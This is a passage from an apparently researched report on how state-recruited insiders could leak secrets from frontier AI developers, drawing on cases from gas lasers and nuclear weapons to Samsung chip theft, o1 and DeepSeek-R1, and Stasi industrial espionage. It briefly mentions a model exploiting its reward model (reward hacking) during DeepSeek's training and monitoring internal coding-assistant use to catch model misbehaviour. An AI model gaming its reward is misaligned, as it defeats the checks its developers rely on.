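All these numbers are invented and the real ones are unknown, so informed people can reach opposite conclusions about the same threat. The calculation also counts only the company's own interests. Slower research sets a developer back against every competitor, while a theft may help only one foreign rival. A government worried about that rival could reasonably want more security than the company would choose. That is an argument for public funding or legal requirements at the higher security levels, where Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect companies to need government help.

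### AI assistants that see across compartments

A company's own AI tools can undo some of this compartmentalisation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that coding assistants with broad access to a company's code, or systems that automate research, might reveal information to people who are not authorised to see it. Security staff at frontier AI companies have described this as a growing concern.

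An AI assistant may search files using its own permissions instead of those of the person asking. If it can read ten compartments and an employee is allowed into only one, an innocent question about a similar problem elsewhere could bring back an answer from the other nine. A recruited employee would benefit from the same mistake.

The second way is through training. If a developer trains an internal model on its own code and research notes, the model may learn some of their contents and repeat them to anyone who uses it. Changing the permissions on the original documents would not remove the information from the model. Anyone who stole the model's weights might also get some of the company's methods.

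Developers can reduce both risks. They can give an assistant the same permissions as the person using it, so that it finds only what that employee could have opened directly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also call for control, starting at level 2, over the use of insights as training data, and at level 4 they rule out AI coding assistants that do not run locally. These restrictions make an assistant less useful when they limit it to part of the codebase.

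AI assistants may also help the defenders, because a company can log every question an employee asks them, while a conversation between colleagues in a corridor leaves no record. In its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists automatic monitoring of internal use of Claude Code, its coding assistant. This monitoring is mainly meant to catch misbehaviour by the model, but similar records could show that an employee had been asking about projects far outside their job.

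## How much technical knowledge could a researcher pass on from memory?

A researcher could probably describe the main design choices of their own project from memory in an afternoon. They could not recite the code, and they might struggle to explain how they know a training run is going wrong. No study appears to have measured how much of a training recipe AI researchers can reproduce from memory. The best evidence comes from other technologies, where people have tried to copy something difficult from a description, notes or the advice of someone who had already done it.

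Sociologists of science distinguish explicit knowledge from tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes definitions in which explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols and then stored or copied, while tacit knowledge has not been written down and perhaps cannot be. An AI model's architecture, its data mix (how much of the training text is computer code, for instance) and its learning rate (which sets how far each training step moves the weights) are all explicit, and each fits in a sentence or a short table. Tacit knowledge includes knowing how to tell a harmless fluctuation in a training run from the first sign of failure, or guessing which methods that work in a small test will still work in a full-size run. Newcomers usually learn these skills by working beside someone who has them.

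### The laser that nobody built from written sources alone

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how a new kind of gas laser spread between laboratories. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in early 1970, two years after first getting it to work. Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their staff and the North Americans who had helped them. The laser was small and cost between £500 and £2,000. Anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Yet nobody Collins interviewed had built a working one from written sources alone, even with internal reports, though several had tried.

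The laboratories that succeeded had learned from visits, telephone calls or people changing jobs. Collins mapped 12 links through which usable knowledge had passed, four of which involved somebody moving for a long period. Even a friendly visit often failed, because the experts did not fully understand their own machine. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A British laboratory found that precision impossible to achieve, but another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

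An honest informant can therefore pass on mistaken beliefs about what matters. Some of the scientists also answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors missed whatever they did not know to ask about. A spy who coaxes information out of an unwitting researcher has the same problem. A knowing recruit can volunteer the missing detail, but only if they realise it matters.

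The study is weaker evidence against written instructions than it first appears. Some of the scientists told Collins that the early articles were more misleading than helpful, and he thought their authors had mainly wanted to claim priority. An insider writing for a sponsor has no such reason to hold back. Tacit knowledge also didn't give the Canadians a long lead, since a British and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind them on the more advanced version.

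Delays can be much longer. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes Russian measurements of sapphire's quality factor, which indicates how slowly a vibrating object loses energy. Western laboratories did not manage to repeat them until 1999, about 20 years later. Collins blames missing tacit knowledge for at least some of that delay.

### The atomic bomb after Klaus Fuchs

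*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) similarly argues that if all the experienced designers died without training successors, a later generation would have to partly reinvent the bomb.

In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet designers set out to copy it. They had excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, but still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original, according to *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi's newspaper summary of their research.

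Those four years reflect more than the time needed to acquire tacit knowledge, because the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists other things a nuclear programme requires, including processing plants, computing power, money and institutions able to manage a huge construction project. We also don't know how long the Soviet designers would have taken without Fuchs.

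Britain is the better test of how much people can pass on from memory, because several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. Britain too began by trying to copy the design, took longer than the original project and ended up with a significantly different bomb. Los Alamos had needed several thousand staff, so a few returning scientists could hardly have known everything. A recruited AI researcher would have the same limitation at a company where hundreds of people contribute to a model.

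But a sponsor may not need a faithful copy. Mackenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take shortcuts might build a crude bomb reasonably quickly.

### Why advanced weapons became harder to copy

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that the growing complexity of weapons has made them harder to imitate, despite globalisation and cyber espionage. The F-4 fighter carried about 1,000 lines of software in 1958, and by 2015 the F-35 carried 5.6 million. Gilli and Gilli compare Imperial Germany, which quickly matched British battleships, with China, which has struggled for a long time to match the American F-22.

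They say copying is cheaper than inventing only if the imitator can build up the necessary skills and facilities fairly easily and the inventor's know-how spreads fairly easily. They think modern weapons meet neither condition. For example, the Walker spy ring gave the Soviet Union information about how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but the existing milling machines in Soviet factories were not accurate enough to use it.

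In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the Gillis answered an objection about China's progress in stealth. They wrote that China also lagged in jet engines and aerospace software, and that a single-engine fighter cannot tolerate even a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure. Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the Gillis' argument in *Correspondence* (2019), in the same journal as the original article. In an earlier passage that the Gillis quote, Horowitz warned that military technology might become increasingly "lootable" as it drew more on commercial technology.

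AI looks closer to Horowitz's case. The Gillis' argument depends heavily on weapons production being specialised. A car factory cannot switch to making stealth aircraft, and even a shipbuilder and an aerospace company have little in common. A Chinese AI company, by contrast, already does much the same work as an American one, with similar software and similarly trained staff, and differs mainly in its chips.

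### Former ASML engineers and a Chinese lithography machine

People who know how to make a machine can also move to the country that wants it. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits on chips, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that former ASML engineers had built a prototype in a secret laboratory in Shenzhen. The report relies largely on two anonymous people with knowledge of the project.

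They said the prototype was finished in early 2025 and could generate extreme ultraviolet light, but had not produced a working chip as of that December. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

Copying the machines would have been nearly impossible without the engineers' intimate knowledge of the technology, according to the same sources. ASML's former head of light source technology now has a team in Shanghai that filed eight patents on such light sources in 18 months. The project also had parts from older ASML machines, about 100 recent graduates taking components apart and reassembling them, and thousands of engineers in the wider programme.

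The engineers could not bring the precision mirrors, which ASML buys from Carl Zeiss in Germany, and the Chinese researchers have struggled to obtain anything comparable. An ASML engineer may know exactly what a mirror has to do without knowing how to make one. The prototype is also many times larger than the machine it is modeled on.

ASML took about 18 years to get from its first working prototype in 2001 to commercially available chips in 2019. China would take only five if it went from a prototype in 2025 to commercial chips in 2030. But the 2030 date is a forecast, and ASML had to prove that such a machine was possible at all.

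These engineers had left ASML and could work on the Chinese machine full time for years. An insider who stays at the company keeps access to new secrets but cannot work alongside the sponsor's engineers as they learn. A sponsor that mainly lacks skill might therefore gain more from hiring an insider away than from leaving them in place.

### Samsung's memory-chip process on paper

The other recent case concerns DRAM, the working memory in computers and AI servers. On 23 December 2025, South Korean prosecutors announced charges against ten people over technology that had reached the Chinese chipmaker CXMT. They alleged that a Samsung researcher who was leaving for CXMT copied out hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand and that CXMT later used the notes to reconstruct the process, according to *S. Korea Charges 10 with Leaking DRAM Technology to China's CXMT*.

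Samsung had spent five years developing the process, which had more than 600 steps. The notes included gas flow ratios and settings for photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to pattern a chip (Tom's Hardware's *Former Samsung engineer accused of giving 10nm DRAM data to China's CXMT*). They filled 12 pages, or about 50 steps a page, according to domain-b's *South Korea indicts 10 in multi-trillion won chip espionage*. Samsung invested about 1.6 trillion won, according to Digitimes, and *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China* (Diep Anh, 2025) values the technology at over $1 billion.

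The researcher allegedly copied the steps from company records, so the case doesn't quite show what someone could pass on from memory. It does show that an expensive process can be written down on very little paper. If each step had only five settings, 600 steps would involve 3,000 numbers, which hardly anyone could recall without mistakes.

Former Samsung employees have since described the recipe as central to CXMT's plans. One of them, Jeon, testified that CXMT's leaders had intended from the beginning to build on Samsung's process and had no research institutes of their own at the time (Farooqui, 2026, *Top China memory firm wanted to use stolen Samsung secrets*). In September, a former Samsung manager who had already been convicted admitted wrongdoing for the first time on appeal and said that CXMT used Samsung's process (채, 2026, *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*). The manager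 was appealing a long sentence and had reasons to seem cooperative, but the two accounts agree.

Jeon joined CXMT in 2016, and prosecutors say the company first mass-produced this class of chip in 2023, about seven years later. That was longer than Samsung had spent on development, though CXMT was also building a chipmaker from nothing. CXMT had hired other Samsung engineers who could interpret the notes, so nobody can say how it would have fared with only the 12 pages.

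### What is different about AI

AI research leaves a more exact record than laser building did. A second laboratory can reproduce a setting from a configuration file exactly by typing in the same number, without a skilled machinist. A larger share of AI know-how should therefore be explicit, and easier for a recruit to pass on, than in any of the hardware cases.

The largest training runs are probably the exception. A run on tens of thousands of chips depends on how a particular network behaves, how often its parts fail and when staff decide to stop and restart. Engineers who have handled several such runs know things that a configuration file doesn't contain, though some of that experience would not help a sponsor that uses different chips.

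The sponsor's own experience matters at least as much. The leading Chinese developers are months behind their American rivals and have already learned most of the craft by training large models themselves. A single missing fact could be useful to them within days. A government with no serious AI laboratory would be closer to CXMT's position in 2016 and would need experienced people as well as facts.

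### A one-sentence idea and a training pipeline

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe insights by six properties. Complexity, access, medium and observability affect how hard an insight is to protect, while transferability and shelf life affect how much it is worth to a thief. The table applies these properties to two different secrets, and its judgements about each are inferences.

| Property | Question | "Train a smaller model on more data" | A custom training pipeline |
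|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | How much is there to convey? | A sentence and a ratio | Tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Access | Who needs it for their work? | Anyone who plans a large training run | Several teams, each handling a part |
| Medium | Where does it exist? | Heads, slides and planning documents | Code, settings, logs and working habits |
| Observability | What can outsiders infer? | Something, since speed and price hint at a model's size | Little beyond the quality of the results |
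| Transferability | Where else does it work? | Almost any large language model | Partly tied to one developer's chips and network |
| Shelf life | How long does it stay valuable? | Until a rival runs the same tests | Longer as a whole, though parts go out of date |

The short idea is real, was published long ago, and is among the examples given by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. The computation needed to train a language model is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A developer with a fixed computing budget can therefore halve the size of the model and double the data. Until 2022 most developers favoured large models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, then reported results from more than 400 models trained to find the best balance. Their Chinchilla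 model, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, with 280 billion weights and 300 billion tokens, for about the same computation.

DeepMind needed hundreds of training runs to establish that a model should be trained on about 20 tokens per weight instead of about one, but an employee could have explained this in a sentence. A sponsor could have checked the claim on small models, so it would not have had to trust the source. But the secret would have lost its value when DeepMind published the result.

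A pipeline is much harder to pass on. One with 30,000 lines averaging 40 characters would contain 1.2 million characters, about as much text as a 200,000-word book. A researcher could still describe the stages in order, name the tools, give the settings they chose themselves and warn which steps tend to fail. The sponsor's engineers could then write their own version, which takes much less work with AI coding tools. They would also avoid some of the failed experiments, whose value the next section discusses.

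The settings would be the hardest part to pass on accurately. As an invented example, suppose the pipeline has 200 settings that matter and the researcher remembers each correctly with 95 per cent probability. On average ten will be wrong, and the chance that all 200 are right is 0.95^200, or about 1 in 29,000. For an idea with only two settings, the chance that both are right is 90 per cent. A wrong setting usually lowers performance somewhat rather than ruining the model, but the sponsor would not know which settings were wrong.

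A researcher's account may omit details that seem unimportant. A member of the Canadian laser laboratory told Collins that another group's success had depended on an electrical property of its transformer that everyone had considered insignificant. A large pipeline probably contains similar details, including fixes whose purpose nobody remembers.

### How much difference one trick makes

Even a perfectly remembered technique may be worth little. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 model evaluations to estimate the eight-month halving time for computing needs quoted earlier. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from about 5 to 14 months, equivalent to an annual efficiency gain of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. The paper also found that growth in computing power had improved performance more than better algorithms had.

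An average rate doesn't show whether progress came from a few large discoveries or a steady supply of small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) reports small-scale experiments that removed important innovations to measure how much each had contributed. Together, these innovations explained less than a tenfold gain, out of the 22,000-fold total estimated by earlier work. Other innovations described in the literature accounted for less than another tenfold gain.

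Much of the remainder came from improvements that grow with scale, mainly the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer. Suppose a model's error falls in proportion to C^−a under the old design and C^−b under the new one, where C is computing power. Ignoring constants, the new design's advantage is then C^(b/a − 1), which grows with C if b is larger than a. If b/a were 1.1, a millionfold increase in computing power would quadruple the advantage. After allowing for such effects, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 6,930-fold gain.

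Most techniques a recruit could report would therefore probably bring modest gains. If each one improved efficiency by 10 per cent and the gains multiplied in full, a sponsor would need about 12 to get a threefold gain (1.1^12 ≈ 3.1). A well-placed researcher might know a dozen. But if the sponsor already knew about half of them from its own work or from reading, the other six would give only a 1.8-fold gain. A later section covers how many months of research such a gain might save.

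In rare cases, a recruit might know of a discovery as important as the transformer, which would be worth more than everything else the recruit could pass on. Its value would depend on the sponsor's computing power, because a laboratory limited to small training runs could gain little from the idea.

This research mostly concerns pre-training up to 2023, and post-training has mattered more since. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) provides newer evidence on the cost of running models. It found that the price of a given benchmark performance had been falling five- to tenfold a year, and attributed about a threefold annual gain to algorithms after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between suppliers. This suggests that rapid progress continued, but doesn't show how much of that progress depended on any one secret.

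### What researchers will know when AI does more of the work

An engineer who did not write the code will remember less of it. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its Claude models had written more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. In a September post on the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Humans supervised that work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

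People who direct and review AI agents still learn what the team tried and whether it worked. They probably learn less about why a particular function was written a certain way, or which small correction kept a run stable. The knowledge a recruit could pass on from memory should therefore shift from detailed methods towards goals and results.

AI agents work from written instructions and leave code, logs and summaries, so some of what an engineer once knew only from experience may now exist as text. A recruit with permission to read those records could learn about work they had not done themselves.

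The sponsor will have AI agents too. If those agents can turn a rough description into a working pipeline, the 30,000 lines of code offer less protection and the short description becomes more valuable. That would weaken one of the main lessons of the laser and bomb cases, in which recipients had to develop the missing skills slowly and by hand.

Nuclear weapons design is one reason to doubt that human judgement will soon stop mattering. By the 1990s, American designers relied on simulation programs of up to a million lines, running on the most powerful supercomputers. The designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed insisted that the programs did not remove the need for judgement, and only a few dozen people in the country had the full experience. Those programs could not do research and today's AI agents can, so the comparison may not hold for long. While it holds, a sponsor would have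 fewer researchers worth recruiting, and each would know more that matters.

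## What is it worth to know where a developer's research is heading?

A developer that is behind might save about a fifth of its research computing, under the assumptions below, if it knew where a leading developer's research was heading. It might also save some months, though that is harder to estimate. Research direction is easier to pass on than most technical secrets because much of it fits in a sentence, and many people who write no research code know parts of it.

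### Three kinds of knowledge, and who has them

An insider might know what works, what failed, or what the company is about to do. The table gives an invented example of each. The last two columns are inferences from what each job involves.

| Knowledge | Example | Who probably has it | When it loses value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something works | A training method keeps improving as the company adds chips | The project's researchers, their managers, executives, staff preparing the launch | When the company announces it or outsiders work it out |
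| An attempt failed | Six months on a search method produced nothing | The researchers who tried it, research managers, whoever allocated the chips | When someone publishes the same failure, or finds a way to make the method work |
| What the company plans | The next big training run starts in spring on a new supplier's chips | Executives, finance, purchasing, data-centre planners, lawyers, assistants | When the company acts on the plan or drops it |

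An employee in purchasing sees the chip order but may not know the reason for it. Executives usually know both, and the hidden recorder at OpenAI was in a room where they discussed such plans.

Compartments protect a developer's research direction less well than its methods, and they reveal some of that direction even when they work as intended. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a fictional researcher who wants to learn about another team's training recipe. At level 3 she receives a cleaned-up summary of how the recipe's efficiency varies with the mix of data, without the techniques. The recipe stays secret, but she learns that the data mix matters and roughly how much, which a rival would also like to know.

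### What OpenAI disclosed about o1, and what it withheld

Reasoning models are the best recent example of a research direction that became public before the method did. A reasoning model writes a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI announced the first one, o1, on 12 September 2024.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) disclosed that the company had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve o1's chain of thought. It also charted how o1 kept improving with more of this training and with more time to think. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for US high school students, o1 averaged 74 per cent with one attempt per problem, compared with 12 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. A competitor could therefore learn what kind of training to fund and that the spending would probably pay off.

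The announcement did not include the algorithm, the training data or the size of the model. OpenAI also hid the raw chains of thought from users and showed a summary instead, giving competitive advantage as one of several reasons. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Willison took this to mean that OpenAI did not want rivals training their own models on o1's reasoning.

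Attempts to replicate o1 appeared quickly. By November, *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024) compared seven, including two by its own team and an early version of DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek published the full R1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI announced o1, and Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, unveiled its Kimi k1.5 at almost the same time, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi k1.5, China's next o1 competitor* (2025).

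R1 was a match for o1 in mathematics. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the 2024 AIME and a later version of o1 scored 79.2. On the 2025 exam, which came out after R1's training, o1 scored 80 per cent and R1 scored 75.

### Did the followers need the announcement?

OpenAI kept o1's method secret, yet at least one competitor had a comparable model within four months, so knowing the goal may have been enough. If so, an insider could have given a sponsor most of what it needed in one conversation about o1 early in 2024.

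The other reading is that the followers were already on the way. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on the model, supports this in part. The reinforcement learning algorithm it describes came from a paper that DeepSeek researchers had published in early 2024, months before o1. For each question, the model writes a group of answers (16 in R1's training) and a program marks them. The algorithm then gives each answer an "advantage":

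advantage = (answer's reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. DeepSeek could apply this to long chains of thought without learning anything from OpenAI about algorithms.

DeepSeek also describes an experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model released in August 2024. After about 10,000 training steps, the model scored 22.3 per cent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9 per cent for its standard instruction-tuned version. The paper says this was "prior to the launch" of o1, which could date the experiment or only the model's release. If it dates the experiment, DeepSeek was training models to reason in this way before OpenAI announced o1. But DeepSeek has an interest in presenting its work as independent.

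DeepSeek acknowledges that its web training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, although it says it did not deliberately add any in the last phase of pre-training. R1 may therefore have benefited from OpenAI's outputs, as well as from OpenAI's announcement or DeepSeek's own research.

The second reading seems closer to the truth for DeepSeek, which had a suitable algorithm, a strong base model and people who knew how to use both. The announcement probably still helped DeepSeek by making this line of work look worth a large investment. Knowing the goal alone would have been worth much less to a laboratory without such an algorithm, model and staff.

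The other followers' work also suggests that knowing only the goal left much of the method to be worked out. In December 2024, three months after the announcement, *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) set out a roadmap for reproducing o1. Two of its central elements were search, in which a model explores many possible solutions, and "dense" rewards, which guide the model along the way. DeepSeek had already tried versions of both and abandoned them.

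An insider could have told a sponsor about reasoning models sooner. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the concept as an example of an insight that outsiders easily notice. The sponsor would have had an advantage only while OpenAI kept the model private, which might have been months. After 12 September, the same information was public.

### What DeepSeek's failures could have saved others

DeepSeek's R1 paper is unusual in describing what did not work. Early in R1's development, the company tried process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Its researchers found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct. The model being trained also learned to exploit the reward model, a problem known as reward hacking, and retraining the reward model took more computing power.

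They also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible moves and helped computers master the game of Go. The search needs a second model to estimate how promising each partial answer is, and according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), that model proved hard to train. Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 also did without tree search.

Anyone following the December roadmap could have spent months rediscovering these problems. An insider at DeepSeek could have explained both failures in a few minutes, without having to memorize any code or settings. But DeepSeek published the failures in January, so a tip in December would have given about a month's head start.

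Reports of failure are also easy to misinterpret. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, which consistently failed to improve meaningfully on the AIME. Gains appeared when the researchers moved to models with 32 billion or more weights. A source who left after the first experiments would have honestly told a sponsor that the method did not work.

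A wrong setting can lead to the same mistake. DeepSeek compared its algorithm with an older one, PPO, on a set of mathematics problems. PPO did considerably worse with one setting at its default of 0.95, but nearly as well once the researchers changed it to 1.0. A report that PPO failed would have described the first result accurately but misled anyone deciding whether to use PPO.

DeepSeek cautions that its failures do not prove that the approaches it abandoned cannot produce good reasoning models. A sponsor would need to know how large the test was, what the researchers varied and why they stopped. The people who ran the test can answer those questions, while a manager may remember only that it failed.

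A report of success is easier to use, because a sponsor that knows a method works at large scale has a reason to continue when its own small tests give disappointing results. OpenAI's announcement may have helped DeepSeek in this way, although DeepSeek does not say whether its failures with small models came before or after the announcement.

### How much computing a follower could save

The final training run, which produces the model a company releases, accounts for a small part of its research computing. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated that about a tenth of that went to the final runs of released models, excluding the experimental runs that prepared for them.

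Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, added two Chinese companies that disclosed their computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

| Company | Period of spending | Research computing | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
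| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These shares are rough. About 40 per cent of MiniMax's estimated final-run spending comes from one video model, whose cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. The shares are also of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

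The remaining 77 to 90 per cent paid for failed experiments, but also for successful ones, basic research, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. No developer appears to publish the share spent on failed experiments.

For a rough estimate, let *f* be the share of a follower's research computing that goes to final runs, *w* the share of the rest that goes to failed experiments, and *s* the share of those failures that it can skip. Then:

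share of computing saved = (1 − *f*) × *w* × *s*

Suppose *f* is 10 per cent, as at OpenAI, and half of the rest goes on failures. Suppose also that an insider knows about two-thirds of the failures the sponsor would otherwise repeat, and the sponsor trusts the insider's account of 60 per cent of those. The sponsor can then skip 40 per cent of its failures (2/3 × 0.6), which saves 18 per cent of its research computing (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4).

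Both *w* and *s* are guesses, and the saving depends heavily on them. If each is 20 per cent, the saving is about 4 per cent. If each is 70 per cent, it is 44 per cent.

The saving also depends on the sponsor's budget, not the victim's. With the same values for *w* and *s*, a company that spent as much as OpenAI did in 2024 would save $900 million, while MiniMax would save about $22 million. A small laboratory cannot save money on experiments it could not have afforded, but it might gain more by using its few large runs on an approach it knows will work.

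Budgets have grown greatly since then. Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected 2025 spending on research computing at about $9 billion. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on all computing in 2026, roughly triple its total computing budget for 2025. The 2026 figure includes serving users, so it does not show how much will go to experiments. If the share spent on experiments has stayed similar, a leading developer's failed experiments now cost far more than they did in 2024.

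If followers already save a lot by learning from leaders, they should spend a larger share of their computing on final runs. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax fits this pattern and Z.ai does not, but they consider three companies too few for a firm conclusion.

Skipping failures also saves time, which may matter more to a government than the money. If a laboratory would have tried two bad ideas in turn, for three months each, a warning saves six months. If it would have tried them alongside a good idea, the warning frees chips and staff but may not speed up the result. A team that skips an experiment also misses any skill it would have gained by running it.

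### What direction tells a government beyond its laboratories

Some of this knowledge would be useful even to a government without a serious AI laboratory. There is very little public evidence of governments using it this way, so what follows is mostly inference.

Timing is probably the most useful thing to learn. If a government knows that a rival's next model will be much better at finding software flaws, and roughly when it will be ready, it can start repairing its own systems earlier. It might also hurry or delay a trade negotiation or a large purchase of AI services.

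Some facts about a developer's suppliers are public. Epoch AI reports, for example, that SpaceX, which develops its own AI models, rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. An insider in purchasing or finance might also know when such a contract ends, what would happen if the supplier withdrew and which part the company cannot get elsewhere. A hostile government could use those answers to decide where pressure would hurt the company most, while the company's own government would want them to protect against that pressure.

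An insider who works on government contracts might know what the company is building for a defence ministry or an intelligence agency. This could be worth more to a foreign intelligence service than a training method, because it concerns what a rival state will be able to do. Much of that work is presumably classified, so an employee without clearance might know only that a contract exists and how many people have moved to it.

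Companies publish some of this information themselves. Denain and Wu took their figures for MiniMax and Z.ai from stock-market documents and hoped for similar data when OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic listed their shares. As more developers go public, an insider's knowledge of past spending will lose value, but knowledge of the next year's plans will stay valuable because companies rarely disclose those in detail.

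### Could an insider also slow or misdirect research?

An insider whose colleagues trust their judgement could, in principle, misdirect a developer's research by arguing for a poor idea or understating a good result. A few wasted months at a leading developer could help a rival as much as a stolen method would. The harm would depend on how much influence one person's opinion has over what the company does, and the company can limit it by having a second team repeat any experiment that a large decision depends on.

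There appears to be no public case of a state-recruited insider misdirecting an AI developer's research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concentrate on theft and leakage and mention tampering only in passing. The lack of cases is not very reassuring, because honest researchers also back bad ideas and abandon good ones, so a company that lost six months to a misleading result would have little reason to suspect a foreign government.

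## How much have recruited technology sources delivered in the past?

Most recruited technology sources have delivered little, and a few have delivered a great deal. Estimating the value of an ordinary source requires a full list of what an intelligence service received, including the useless material, and some measure of what the recipients gained from it. A famous success such as Soviet atomic espionage, the best-known precedent, is not enough. East Germany's foreign intelligence service left the closest thing to such a list.

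### East Germany's record of stolen technology

*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) used that list to measure how much East German industry gained from spying in the West between 1970 and 1989. It estimated that without the spying, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. If the ratio was 35 per cent, for instance, it would have been about 30 per cent without the spying. A few high-quality pieces of information produced most of the gain, and gains were larger in industries closer to the West German technological frontier.

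The list comes from a database called SIRA, which survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. It records 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information that the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, received between 1968 and 1989. Each entry has the date, the source's registration number and keywords describing the content. In an earlier draft under the same title, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) matched as many of the 2,000 most common keywords as they could to 16 industries, which let them assign 151,627 items to at least one industry. Computers and electronics had the most, with 100,279 items, followed by chemicals with 33,409.

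Their measure of success was total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. Nobody records this directly, so economists infer it. Glitz and Meyersson used the standard formula

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital such as machinery, L is the number of workers and A is productivity. They set α at about one-third. Productivity growth is then roughly the growth in output per worker minus a third of the growth in capital per worker. If output per worker rises by 10 per cent and capital per worker by 12 per cent, the extra machinery explains 4 points of the growth and productivity the other 6.

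East German statistics are a weak point because the ruling party treated published figures as propaganda. Glitz and Meyersson used figures reconstructed from confidential internal documents, and argued that officials mostly manipulated figures when publishing them. A constant error in an industry's productivity level would also have little effect on their results, because they studied changes over time.

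They then compared industries. In simplified form, their equation is

change in productivity gap over the next three years = ρ × (items received in the past three years / East German output) + other factors

A negative ρ means that industries receiving more secrets caught up with West Germany, or at least fell behind more slowly. The other factors include the initial gap and each country's patent applications, which stand in for its own research. The equation also allows for lasting differences between industries and for events that affected all industries in a given year.

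### Did the stolen information cause the gains?

An industry that received many secrets might have caught up without them. The Stasi could have favoured industries that planners expected to do well, or ones that planners feared were slipping. Spies also find more to take when the target is innovating quickly, but quick innovation widens the target's lead, so a simple comparison could make espionage look less useful than it was.

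Glitz and Meyersson tried to get around this by looking for changes in the flow of information that were unrelated to East German plans. First, they used only the sources already active in 1970, before any later change in the government's priorities, and assumed that each kept the same share of the flow and reported on the same industries. They also looked at productive sources who stopped reporting, perhaps because they had retired or lost their jobs. An industry then received less information for reasons that were probably unrelated to its prospects.

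In the draft, both methods gave larger effects than the simple comparison. The estimate based on departing sources was more than twice as large, though the differences were not statistically significant. That estimate would be too high if West German investigators had concentrated on the fastest-advancing industries, but Glitz and Meyersson found no evidence of this.

Another test used 18 other developed countries, including France, Japan and the United States. East Germany did not share its stolen secrets with them, so the secrets should not have helped them catch up with West Germany. The estimates showed no significant catching up in any of them. Luxembourg had a weakly significant result in the opposite direction, but one such result is likely to occur by chance among so many countries.

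These tests make a good case that espionage helped, but the size of the benefit is less certain. In the draft, weighting industries by output instead of employment raised the estimated effect by more than half, and counting items in proportion to their keywords raised it further. The draft's overall estimate was also much smaller than the published one. In the draft, the 1989 productivity gap of 189 per cent would have been 6.3 percentage points wider without espionage, which would lower the East-to-West ratio by only about 2 per cent. Because there are only 16 industries to compare, the 13.3 per cent figure is better treated as a sign of a substantial effect than as a precise measurement.

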